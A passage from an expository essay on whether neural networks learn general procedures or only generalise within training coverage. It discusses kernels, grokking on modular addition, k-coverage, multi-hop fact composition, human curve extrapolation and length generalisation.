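so the trained model's answer must stay close to the untrained model's. With the decaying kernel in the table, A is about 4.39. At x = 5, δ is about 0.00012, so the prediction is within 0.0006 of zero, while the rule gives 10. If someone proved that a network's kernel fades in this way along some structural dimension, such as the length of the input, the network could not have learned a procedure that works for all lengths, unless the untrained model already gave the right answers.

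A kernel can also restrict which functions a model can learn, regardless of distance. The kernel xx′ produces only straight lines through the origin, so a model that uses it cannot learn x² from any number of examples. For squared error, *On Interpolation Formulas* proves that once training has leveled off, and under some further assumptions, the remaining error lies almost entirely in the part of the target function that the trained kernel cannot represent.

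Anyone who argues from these formulas that networks cannot go beyond their examples therefore has to show that the trained kernel is restricted in one of these ways. The evidence has to be independent of the network's failures, since otherwise the kernel would only redescribe them. The kernels that Bell and colleagues computed grew stronger in most directions away from the data, so one cannot assume that a trained kernel weakens with distance from the data.

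## When the learned representation does the algorithm's work

A network's last step may only copy the answer of the nearest training example. This is enough if the encoder has already grouped the inputs by their correct answers. For example, if the encoder puts odd numbers in one cluster and even numbers in another, copying the nearest example's label correctly classifies a new number. The coverage account then describes the readout correctly, but it doesn't explain how the encoder came to group the inputs this way.

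### Odd and even numbers

Suppose a learner sees the integers 0 to 9, each labeled odd or even, and gives any new number the label of its nearest neighbor among them. On the ordinary number line, 9 is the nearest neighbor of every larger number, so the learner calls all of them odd, including even numbers such as 10.

Now suppose an encoder first turns each number x into (−1)^x, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The number 10 becomes 1, the same point as 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the learner correctly classifies it as even. With this encoder, the nearest neighbor gives the right answer for every integer.

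The encoder could instead be a table with ten entries that maps 0 to 1, 1 to −1, and so on up to 9. On the training numbers, it produces the same representation as (−1)^x, so it can use the same readout. The table has no entry for 10, but a real network produces some output for any input it can receive, so a network implementing the table would map 10 to whatever value its parameters happened to produce.

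These two learners differ only in how their encoders represent numbers outside the training set. Testing them on the numbers 0 to 9 could not distinguish them, and neither could inspecting their readouts.

Other encoders mix the two approaches. For example, an encoder could take a number's last digit and look it up in the ten-entry table, which would work for every positive integer. The training examples cover the whole table, but the step that finds the last digit has to work for numbers of any length.

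### Adding on a circle

Researchers have found encoders that perform much of the computation in small networks trained on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number p, and keep only the remainder. Clocks use p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. It soon fitted all the training pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

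The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Its encoder began with a table that had one row of learned values for each of the 113 numbers. After training, these rows placed the numbers around several circles. On each circle, the number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. Later layers combined the coordinates of the two numbers using these identities:

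cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point at the angle w(a + b). Taking the remainder requires no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same point. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. On a single circle, the right answer scores 1, only slightly more than the next point's 0.998. But the network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score above about 2.6. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance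 improved slightly.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the "clock" and describes an alternative, the "pizza", found in similar networks with p = 59 that lacked trainable attention. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. On a clock face, for example, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 0 and 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line. The pizza needs only absolute values, which these networks can compute more easily than the products of coordinates that the clock requires.

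The pizza algorithm is less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular distances between the two numbers. Keeping three circles gave 91.4%, because different circles tend to fail on different pairs.

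### One mechanism, two descriptions

These networks can look like smooth geometric fits or like procedures. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network that Nanda and colleagues studied as having learned an algorithm. This seems right because the network computes intermediate results, uses them to get its answer, and treats every pair the same way.

But the coverage account is also true of this network. Each answer has 113 pairs, and on average about 34 of them were in the training set. The addition step moves a new pair to the same angle as the training pairs with the same sum. Copying the answer of the nearest training pair would therefore work, and that pair is nearest because the network has added the angles.

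Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a kernel machine on the same task in *Emergence in non-neural models*. A kernel machine bases its predictions on how similar a new input is to the training examples. In each round of training, theirs fitted the training data, measured which features of the input most affected its predictions and gave those features more weight in the next round. With p = 61, it fitted the training data perfectly in every round, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then climbed quickly to 100%. In the final learned features, the weight linking any first number to any second number depended only on their sum or difference modulo 61.

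Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable features of this form, trained on every pair, computes the same function as the clock algorithm. The two agree even on inputs that are not pairs of whole numbers, where the training data don't determine the answer. The theorem does not cover machines trained on only some of the pairs, but they conjecture that the same kind of representation explains why those machines succeed. In another experiment, they gave an ordinary kernel machine random features with the right structure, and it did better than the machine that had to learn its features.

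The coverage account does make a distinctive prediction if the measure of similarity must be chosen in advance. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies kernel methods that use a kernel chosen before seeing the data and treat the numbers as interchangeable symbols. It proves that such a method needs at least a fixed share of all possible pairs to generalize well, however large p is. Suitably regularized networks that learn their own features can generalize from about p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. If p grows eightfold, the number of possible pairs grows 64-fold, but the number these networks need grows only 32-fold, so the share they need is halved.

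Mohamadi and colleagues explain in a footnote that their definition requires choosing the kernel before seeing the training data, because any learning algorithm counts as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on that data. This is close to the collapse argument, and it shows that the coverage account has to give up data-dependent kernels to make a prediction that could fail.

### Later work on the circles

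In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They compared hundreds of networks trained with p = 59. In the first layer, each neuron responds to the sum of two waves, one for each input number. If the two waves always line up, the neurons arrange the input pairs in a flat disc, as in the pizza. Otherwise, they arrange the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each number. Networks thought to use the clock also produced the disc, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as first described, does not arise naturally in practice.

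*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together they single out one. Whether two networks count as running the same procedure can therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

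A procedure may also be visible only under the right description. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears when each number is written as a power of a fixed number and relabeled by its exponent. For p = 7, successive powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 corresponds to 3² and 6 to 3³, their product corresponds to 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which a network can do on circles.

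Modular addition is a limited test of the collapse argument because an encoder that starts from a table of 113 rows cannot receive a 114th number, so nobody can test it on a new one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) replaced the symbols with images of numbers. Its diffusion model, a type of network usually used to generate pictures, also learned periodic features and combined them with the same identities. But in the setting where the researchers traced this mechanism, each number had only one image, so the encoder could still have worked like a table.

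### Supplying the circle by hand

Inputs on the number line have no such limit. Aguilar and colleagues found that a network could continue sin(x) beyond its training range if it received (sin x, cos x) instead of x. Like (−1)^x in the parity example, these coordinates put new inputs in the same places as old ones. They also reduced the error on sin(x) from 226.2% to 0.1% for TabPFN, the pretrained model that could not continue x². However, the researchers chose the coordinates, and one of the two, sin x, is the answer itself, so the experiment shows how much a good encoder helps, but not that a network would learn one.

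Aguilar and colleagues name three conditions for continuing correctly beyond the training range:

- The representation has to match the process that generated the data.
- The model has to be able to express the target in that representation.
- The training examples have to cover the representation well enough to identify the right function.

An experiment with real planets shows that good features alone are not enough. The models learned to predict orbital periods from 1,881 planets close to their stars, then made predictions for 481 planets farther out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the orbital distance and the star's mass. With these logarithms as inputs, linear regression had an error of 3.8%, compared with 60.9% for a neural network. Covering the range of inputs can also take many examples. For functions that repeat in each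 of d variables, the models needed roughly 4^d examples, or about 65,000 for eight variables.

In another experiment, networks had to label positions in a sequence with a repeating list of random labels, which they could only memorize. When the researchers gave each position as a point on a circle that completed one turn per repetition of the list, three different architectures labeled later positions with an average error of about 0.2% or less. A memorized list can thus serve an unlimited range of inputs if the encoder maps each input to the right entry. But training did not reliably find the circle's frequency when the networks had to learn it themselves.

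Good performance within the training range does not show that the frequency is right. In a test with four variables, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency 10% too low. Within the training range, the network's error was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the correct one. Outside that range, the errors were 0.258 and 0.008.

### Architectures that match the procedure

Designers can also build part of a procedure into the network. Networks that replace negative values with zero tend to continue in straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that this begins almost immediately outside the training range. Such networks can therefore continue a linear function correctly if their training data extend in every direction, but they fail on most curves.

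This led Xu and colleagues to hypothesize that a network can extrapolate well if its architecture or input features already contain the nonlinear steps of the target procedure, so that its trained parts only have to learn nearly linear steps. They call this hypothesis linear algorithmic alignment.

Their main example is finding shortest paths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance d(u) from the start to each place u:

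new d(u) = the smallest value of d(v) + w(v, u) among u's neighbors v,

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If one neighbor is 5 km from the start and 2 km from u, and another is 3 km from the start and 6 km from u, the new distance is the smaller of 7 and 9, which is 7.

A graph neural network, which processes points joined by links, has a similar structure because it repeatedly updates each point using information from its neighbors. If its designers build in the step that takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn to add two numbers. If the network instead adds up the contributions from each point's neighbors, as is more common, the trained part has to learn to compute the minimum, which is a nonlinear function.

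In experiments, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, but networks that used sums did not. The choice between minimum and sum mattered much less within the training range, where a network can approximate the nonlinear step. The training examples still mattered for networks with the right operation built in. When the task was to find the largest number of links at any point, a network with a built-in maximum did worse after training on simple cycles, where every point has two links.

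These results support the hypothesis about when networks extrapolate, but they are weaker evidence about whether networks discover procedures, because the designers supplied the hardest step. Later tests have the same limitation. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricted transformers in ways suited to modular addition, for example by making them combine the two numbers without regard to order. The restrictions were meant to remove the freedom that lets a network memorize, and the restricted networks generalized sooner. The planet experiment by Aguilar and colleagues suggests that supplying a suitable representation is not always enough, since their neural network failed even though the logarithms had made the target linear. It possibly failed because all the training planets were close to their stars, so the examples did not extend in every direction.

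### How far the encoder reaches

The best reply to the collapse argument is that the two accounts differ on which inputs the encoder will group correctly. The argument requires only a representation that brings inputs with the same answer together. Both (−1)^x and the ten-entry table do this for the numbers 0 to 9, but only (−1)^x does it for 10. An algorithmic explanation implies that the encoder will keep grouping inputs correctly along some structural dimension, such as the size of the numbers. A coverage explanation gives no reason to expect this beyond the training range unless it adds that the encoder maps new inputs onto old ones, and that mapping is then what needs explaining.

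One objection is that this only moves the question back a layer. The encoder is also a trained network, and we can divide it into a smaller encoder and a readout. Perhaps it places 10 with 8 because 10 was already close to some training numbers in an earlier layer. We could then ask why 10 was close to them in that layer.

A method for solving visual analogies shows how the question can shift from a network's later layers to the representation they receive. In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) trained networks on problems such as "A is to B as C is to D", where the items were squares of different sizes, brightnesses and positions. The networks were trained on only the lowest 7 of 42 levels on each scale, then tested on higher levels. The researchers added a step that subtracts the average of the four items and divides by their spread.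 For sizes 1, 3, 2 and 4, this gives −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34, and it gives the same values for sizes 36, 38, 37 and 39. The later layers can therefore receive exactly the same input for a new problem as for an old one.

The step considerably improved extrapolation, but it acted on the output of an image encoder trained only on small, dim squares, not on the sizes themselves. For the values to match exactly, the encoder would have to represent the difference between sizes 36 and 38 the same way as the difference between 1 and 3. The step makes the later layers' task easier, but whether the whole network extrapolates still depends on the encoder.

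The question can be moved back only so far, because a network has a finite number of layers and training does not choose the raw input. If the input is a string of digits, 10 and 8 share no digit, so some operation in the network has to bring them together, and we can ask which inputs that operation handles correctly. In the last-digit encoder, the training examples fully explain the ten-entry table, but the range of inputs the encoder handles correctly depends on how it finds the last digit. If it always reads the first digit, it will be right about 0 to 9 and wrong about 10. Moving the question back can therefore narrow it to a smaller part of the network, and the answer may differ between parts.

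The reply about range does not help when no inputs lie outside the range. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied takes pairs of numbers, and each number is one of only 113. Once training has placed all 113 correctly on the circles, the two accounts predict the same output for every possible pair.

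## Training coverage as a testable hypothesis

The coverage account is testable only if researchers can identify in advance which new inputs the training data cover. Chang and colleagues define coverage using only the training examples, so one can compute it before training a network.

### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Suppose each input has three symbols and the training data contain five examples. The table shows their answers.

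| First two symbols | Third symbol 1 | Third symbol 2 | Third symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | P | Q | R |
| cd | P | Q | not in training |

The strings ab1 and cd1 had the same answer, as did ab2 and cd2. A learner might therefore treat ab and cd as interchangeable and answer R for cd3.

The definition has three parts:

- Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts and give the same answer in all of them. A context is the rest of the input. Here, ab and cd are functionally 2-equivalent.
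- The substitution graph has a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping functionally k-equivalent fragments turns one into the other.
- The k-coverage of the training data is every input that one can reach from a training example along these lines.

So cd3 is in the 2-coverage, because a line joins it to ab3, but not in the 3-coverage, because ab and cd share only two contexts. If the answer to cd2 had been S, ab and cd would have disagreed in a shared context, and cd3 would be outside the k-coverage for every k.

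A path can have several steps. If another fragment, ef, matched cd in two further contexts, a path could reach ef3 through cd3 even if ef and ab had never appeared in the same context.

A network that relies only on such swaps has no basis for its predictions outside the coverage. Chang and colleagues attribute any success there to another mechanism. Such success would refute the claim that a particular network relies only on swaps, but it would not change the definition.

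### Random tables of 50 symbols

To test the idea, they used the two-step task t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). The first table, f₁, turns two symbols into an intermediate result, and the second, f₂, combines that result with a third symbol. With 50 symbols, each table has 2,500 entries, which the researchers filled at random. They set aside 30% of the entries in each table and drew 10,000 training examples from the roughly 61,000 inputs that use only the remaining entries. They trained an eight-layer transformer on only the inputs and final answers.

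One test set contained new combinations of table entries that had each appeared in training. Accuracy on these inputs rose with the largest k for which the k-coverage included them. The network learned well-supported inputs early, but its accuracy on those with the least support was still lower after long training. On a second test set, where every input used at least one unseen table entry, accuracy stayed at the chance level of about 2% throughout training.

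A single shared context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 training examples, the 1-coverage already included every input in the first test set, but the network needed about 20,000 examples to generalize fully within a reasonable training time.

A rough calculation suggests why. With 10,000 examples, a typical fragment is functionally 1-equivalent to about 21 fragments that lead to the same intermediate result and about 12 that match it only by chance. Requiring two shared contexts leaves about eight genuine matches and almost no accidental ones.

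### How much data coverage requires

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner needs if it generalizes exactly within the k-coverage. With n symbols, it can handle every new combination of familiar table entries once the number of training examples N reaches about n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

This ignores logarithmic factors. They also proved that, for k of 2 or more, somewhat fewer examples are not enough for some two-step tasks.

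A simplified version of the argument shows where the exponent comes from.

1. There are n² fragments and n intermediate results, so about n fragments lead to each result.
2. A given input is in the training data with probability p = N/n³. Two fragments therefore share about np² contexts on average. When this number is small, the probability that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k.
3. For swaps to connect all n fragments with the same result, each fragment needs at least one partner, so n(np²)^k has to be about 1 or more.
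4. Solving for p gives n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k). Multiplying by n³ gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. The number of possible inputs grows faster, as n³.

To measure the exponent in real networks, the researchers varied n from 50 to 200. For each n, they looked for the smallest training set that gave 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 passes after fitting the training data. They also tried a three-step chain and a task in which two first-step results feed into a final table.

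| Network size | Two steps | Two parallel steps, then a third | Three steps in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million parameters | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million parameters | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The main text gives slightly different values, 2.43 and 2.58, for the two longer tasks. Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.00 on the two-step task for Mamba, an architecture without attention.

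The two-step results fit the theorem, but the theorem allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5 because nobody fixed k in advance. The exponent's stability across network sizes is more informative. A network with 20 times as many parameters could store far more, yet its data requirement grew with the number of symbols at about the same rate. With an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data requirement by about 4.8, whatever the size of the network.

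### One circuit, two descriptions

The network's internal representations also clustered more strongly when there was more training evidence. Chang and colleagues measured clustering as the average similarity between representations of fragments with the same intermediate result, minus the average for fragments with different intermediate results. In their summary of the results, they report a difference of 0.28 for inputs with a largest k of one or two, 0.43 for three and 0.50 for more than three. The difference was 0.00 for inputs outside the training coverage.

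They also checked whether the network used the clusters. While it processed one input, they inserted an activation from a run in which the first two symbols led to a different intermediate result. Inserting it in the lower layers, at the position of the second symbol, was enough to push the answer toward the other run's answer.

The network thus turns the first two symbols into a stand-in for the intermediate result, then combines that stand-in with the third symbol. This is a two-step procedure that uses an intermediate result the way column addition uses a carry. The same circuit also does pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it, because the network treats all fragments in a cluster as interchangeable.

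The chance accuracy on inputs outside the coverage also favors neither account. Those inputs depend on table entries that never appeared in training. Because the entries are random, even someone who knew the two-step procedure perfectly would have to guess them.

### When one symbol acts twice

In the task that networks failed even with nearly every combination in training, the second symbol enters both tables:

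t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃).

Here, two fragments that lead to the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also have the same second symbol. For example, ab might be interchangeable with cb, but not with cd. In the plain task with 50 symbols, each fragment has about 35 interchangeable partners among those available for training, while in this task it has fewer than one on average. The network therefore gains much less from grouping fragments, which may help explain the failure. Missing coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues found that the problem persists even when coverage is high.

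Their analysis does correctly predict the form of the representations. In the network that eventually reached 96% accuracy, representations hardly clustered by intermediate result (a gap of 0.01), but they did cluster by intermediate result and second symbol together (0.18).

Chang and colleagues describe this as a failure to form a unified representation of the intermediate result. However, the final answers could not have revealed a unified representation, because renaming the intermediate results separately for each second symbol, and changing the second table to match, would leave every answer the same. The data therefore support only the separate clusters that the network formed.

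This explanation no longer applies when the network learns to write out the intermediate result, because each result then has one name regardless of the second symbol. Writing it out improved accuracy, but the network still did not reach perfect accuracy under conditions that were sufficient for the plain task. Its representations also still depended partly on the second symbol.

For plain chains, writing out the steps greatly reduced the data needed. The exponent for three steps fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and chains of two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent. Each written result turns part of the chain into a separate one-step problem.

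### Using a property of an operation

Chang and colleagues filled their tables at random partly to rule out two other ways of generalizing, by using a general property of an operation or by reusing one operation in several places.

Commutativity is one such property. A network that has learned that order never matters can get 7 + 3 from 3 + 7, even if the two have never appeared in a shared context. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that true algorithmic generalization requires acquiring properties like this.

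Even if a network must respect commutativity to have learned an algorithm for addition, doing so isn't enough. A lookup table for 100 numbers can respect it too, by storing one entry per unordered pair, or 5,050 entries instead of 10,000. One could also add "reverse the order" to the permitted swaps, and 7 + 3 would then be covered whenever 3 + 7 was in the training data. With enough extra swaps, any success would count as coverage, so a fair test requires fixing the permitted swaps beforehand.

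The evidence that networks use these properties is mixed. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models learned to handle reordered sums without seeing every order. The models did no better with "+" than with an unfamiliar symbol, which suggests that they learned the property from the examples and did not calculate the sums.

For a stricter test in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) removed every training pair that contained a particular number. They then checked whether the network at least gave the same answer to both orders of each removed pair. For addition modulo 100, two independent guesses would match 1% of the time. The networks' two answers matched more often than that, but the match rate fell early in training and did not recover. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learned some notion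 of commutativity, but not robustly.

No network could reliably add zero to a number that was missing from training. This is a severe test, because the network may have had no way to connect an unseen input symbol with the output symbol for the same number.

### Reusing one operation

The other way to generalize is to apply the same operation at several points. For example, a network can find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" by retrieving one fact, that the performer is John Lennon, and then another, that his spouse is Yoko Ono.

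In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the training questions. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to answer questions that combined two of these facts. A network that passed its activations through the same four layers at least twice learned to do so, but only long after it had fitted the training data.

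In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the ordinary network's problem to the second step. The network could answer when only the first fact was missing from the training questions, but its accuracy was near chance when the second was missing. They explain that the lower layers retrieve a fact shown on its own, so the upper layers learn only to turn the result into an output, but a two-step question requires the upper layers to retrieve the second fact.

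When the upper and lower halves of the network shared their parameters, accuracy rose to 97% with the second fact missing and 84% with both missing. On questions drawn from real-world facts, accuracy was 79% and 66% in the same two cases. The intermediate result also took on nearly the same form as an ordinary input, with a similarity of 0.81, compared with about zero in the ordinary network.

But reuse is not always reliable. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that such networks compose facts in two passes, but imperfectly, particularly outside the training distribution. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) used interventions to show that a network reused an intermediate result in later steps of a chain, but only over a limited range.

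Whether these successes lie outside the coverage depends on which swaps we permit. Chang and colleagues define k-coverage only for inputs of a fixed length. Suppose we also permit swaps that change the length, such as replacing "the performer of Imagine" with "John Lennon". The training data would support this swap if the two phrases behaved alike in other questions, such as those about birthplaces. The question about the performer's spouse then becomes one about John Lennon's spouse, which requires only a single fact that the network has seen, so the training data cover it.

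Coverage is a property of the training data, so it cannot explain why the ordinary network fails when another network trained on the same data succeeds. The two networks differ in whether they can apply an operation to their own results as well as to their inputs.

When a network reuses an operation, its procedure therefore explains something that training coverage does not. But a network can also run a procedure without reuse, as the networks in the random-table experiment did when they ran a two-step procedure without reusing an operation.

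### Sequences of operations

Pruthi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of text operations. Applying the operations in the order the input names them would give the right answer for new sequences too. Yet networks trained only on final outputs failed on new sequences unless a training sequence gave the same final result, which the researchers call composition equivalence. For instance, sorting letters and then taking the most common one gives the same result as taking the most common letter and then sorting.

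When every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, accuracy reached roughly 80%. The result depended on how closely two sequences had to match to count as equivalent.

| Inputs on which equivalent sequences must agree | Accuracy with no equivalents in training | Accuracy with equivalents for all test sequences |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 4% | 70% |
| At least 25% | 8% | 73% |
| At least 50% | 28% | 84% |
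| At least 75% | 68% | 88% |
| At least 95% | 84% | 91% |

Under the strictest definition, the networks seemed to handle new sequences well even when the training data contained no equivalents. But many of these sequences still gave the same results as a training sequence on a large share of inputs. Whether a model has gone beyond its training data can therefore depend on how strictly researchers define equivalence.

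In another version, the operations were six random substitutions of one letter for another, and no two sequences were equivalent. Networks trained on final outputs never got a complete string right for new sequences of two to six operations. Networks that wrote out each step were nearly perfect.

This failure is more informative than a failure to guess unseen table entries, because here the training data can determine the answers. Suppose a learner knows the results of "A then C", "B then C" and "B then D". It can work out the result of "A then D" by applying "A then C", undoing "B then C" and applying "B then D".

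The failure also shows a limit of k-coverage. Pruthi and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Chang and colleagues, who study new data within a fixed task. We can still apply k-coverage here, because the names of the operations are also input symbols and we can look for fragments to swap. Suppose "A then B" turns p into the same letter that "B then A" produces from q. These fragments will give matching results whatever order the other four operations come in. There are 24 such orders, and on average about 15 of them appear in training with both fragments. Many new sequences therefore have strong coverage when each letter is considered separately, yet the networks failed. They may not have learned to treat each letter separately, or they may have needed more training. Either way, coverage shows which answers a learner could reach by swapping fragments, but it does not guarantee that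 a particular network will reach them.

Networks that wrote out their steps had a different weakness. Pruthi and colleagues varied module coverage, which is how well training represents each operation in the positions and next to the neighbors it has in the test. They measured the mismatch in positions as

D = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j),

where k is here the number of operations in the sequence and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when each operation appears equally often at each position in training and testing. As D grew, accuracy fell steadily, even for networks that wrote out every step. A network that ran one general sorting procedure would sort equally well at any position. These networks seem to have learned operations partly position by position, like an adder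 with a separate table for each column.

When equivalent sequences were common, networks that wrote out their steps sometimes gave the right final output despite getting intermediate steps wrong. This did not happen with the random letter substitutions, so equivalences seem to have encouraged shortcuts.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an older language model, to predict the output of computer programs. For each of nine functions, they had six programs that did the same job in different ways. Adding four of the six to the training data substantially improved accuracy on these functions, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. Without those programs, fine-tuning barely helped. The researchers could not control every difference between the programs, and they do not claim that equivalence alone caused the improvement.

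### Shared and distinctive predictions

In a random-table task, the effect of shared contexts on accuracy does not distinguish the coverage account from algorithm learning. A network that runs a two-step procedure still has to learn each table entry from the examples that use it, so it should also do better on entries that appear in more examples. The accounts make different predictions only when a short rule determines answers that the training data do not cover.

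| Prediction | Coverage account | Algorithmic account |
|---|---|---|
| The network guesses when an answer depends on an unseen random entry | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs with the same intermediate result cluster together when the data support it | Yes, if the network answers by swapping | Yes, if the procedure computes that result |
| In a task with a short rule, accuracy on a new input depends on how many training contexts support it | Yes | Not once the network has learned the rule |
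| In a task with a short rule, the network guesses outside the coverage | Yes | Not once the network has learned the rule |
| Networks trained on the same data can generalize to the same inputs, whatever their architecture | Yes, if they rely only on coverage | Not necessarily |

The coverage account predicts that networks will guess on inputs outside the coverage, and the results for ordinary transformers on two-step questions fit this prediction. The success of networks with shared layers, however, contradicts the account's prediction about architecture. The definition of k-coverage only compares inputs of the same length, so it can't be used to predict what happens on inputs longer than any in training.

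## Testing on longer, deeper and larger inputs

Someone who has learned to add can add longer numbers than the ones they practiced on. The number of digits is a structural dimension, a measure of a problem's size or form that can vary without requiring a different procedure. Other examples are the depth of nested brackets and the number of moves in a puzzle. Researchers often train a network on small problems and test it on larger ones, expecting it to succeed if it has learned the procedure and fail if it relies on similar training examples.

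This is only justified if the test meets three conditions:

- The new inputs lie outside the training coverage on every plausible measure of similarity, including measures that ignore size.
- The procedure that worked on the training inputs still gives the right answers.
- The network could run the procedure at the new size, given its memory, its numerical precision and its way of representing positions.

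The condition about coverage is harder to meet than it looks, because the result can depend on which long strings the tester picks. Suppose a learner has to say whether a string contains more a's than b's. It stores every string of 16 letters with its label, and gives a new string the label of the stored string with the closest proportion of a's. Although this learner only compares examples, it is right about every string of 1,000 letters in which 40% or 60% are a's. If the letters come from coin flips instead, most strings are close to half a's, and the learner gets about 46% of the strings wrong. When a string has 510 a's, the closest stored strings have 8 a's out of 16, so the learner sees a tie and wrongly answers "no".

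### How people continue a curve

Psychologists have used extrapolation to find out whether people learn rules. In *Extrapolation* (1997), DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel trained 108 students to predict how strongly a dose of an unnamed substance would arouse someone. The scale of doses ran from 0 to 100, but the 200 training trials used only doses between 30 and 70. The students then made predictions for doses across almost the whole scale, without feedback. One group learned a straight line, another an exponential curve and another the quadratic curve

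y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12,

which peaks at a dose of 50 and falls to about 10 at doses of 1 and 99.

Students who only repeated remembered answers would have stayed within the range of the training answers, while students who had worked out the formula would have followed the curve down to 10. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic curve, 2 stayed within the range of the training answers, 5 went beyond it only at low doses, and 29 went beyond it at both low and high doses. A few followed the curve closely, but the average predictions of those 29 were 63 at the lowest dose and 81 at the highest. Students who learned the straight line systematically underestimated it outside the training range. These errors did not appear at doses between 30 and 70, where almost everyone was accurate.

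The model that best fitted the results was a hybrid. It stores pairs of doses and answers, as a similarity model does. For a new dose x, it retrieves the answer y₀ for the closest stored dose x₀, works out the slope from neighboring pairs, and extends a straight line:

prediction = y₀ + slope × (x − x₀).

For the quadratic curve, a line through the points at the two highest training doses reaches between 80 and 95 at a dose of 99, depending on the spacing of the training doses. The two pure rule models DeLosh and colleagues tried either followed the functions more closely than people did or erred in different directions. A model that used only associations gave answers that barely went beyond the range of the training answers.

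These results make extrapolation weaker evidence that a learner has learned a rule. The students gave sensible answers far outside the training range, but they could have done so with remembered examples and a general habit of extending lines. That habit is a kind of rule, but not the one that generated the training data. If the true function is a straight line, the habit gives the right answers even when the student hasn't learned the function. The networks that Xu and colleagues studied raise the same problem because they continue most functions in straight lines. An extrapolation test is informative only when the correct continuation differs from the one the learner would produce by default.

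### Positions in a transformer

Length generalization means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Attention by itself largely ignores the order of tokens, so transformers usually include a position encoding, which marks each token's position. If a network learns a separate vector for each position and its training inputs have 16 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 17. The network may then fail on longer inputs even if the rest of its procedure would work.

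One solution is to leave out the positional encodings. This suits a task like sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter, but many tasks depend on order. Another solution is to label the parts of the input, for example by giving digits in the same column the same label. The network can then match labels instead of counting positions.

### Short programs

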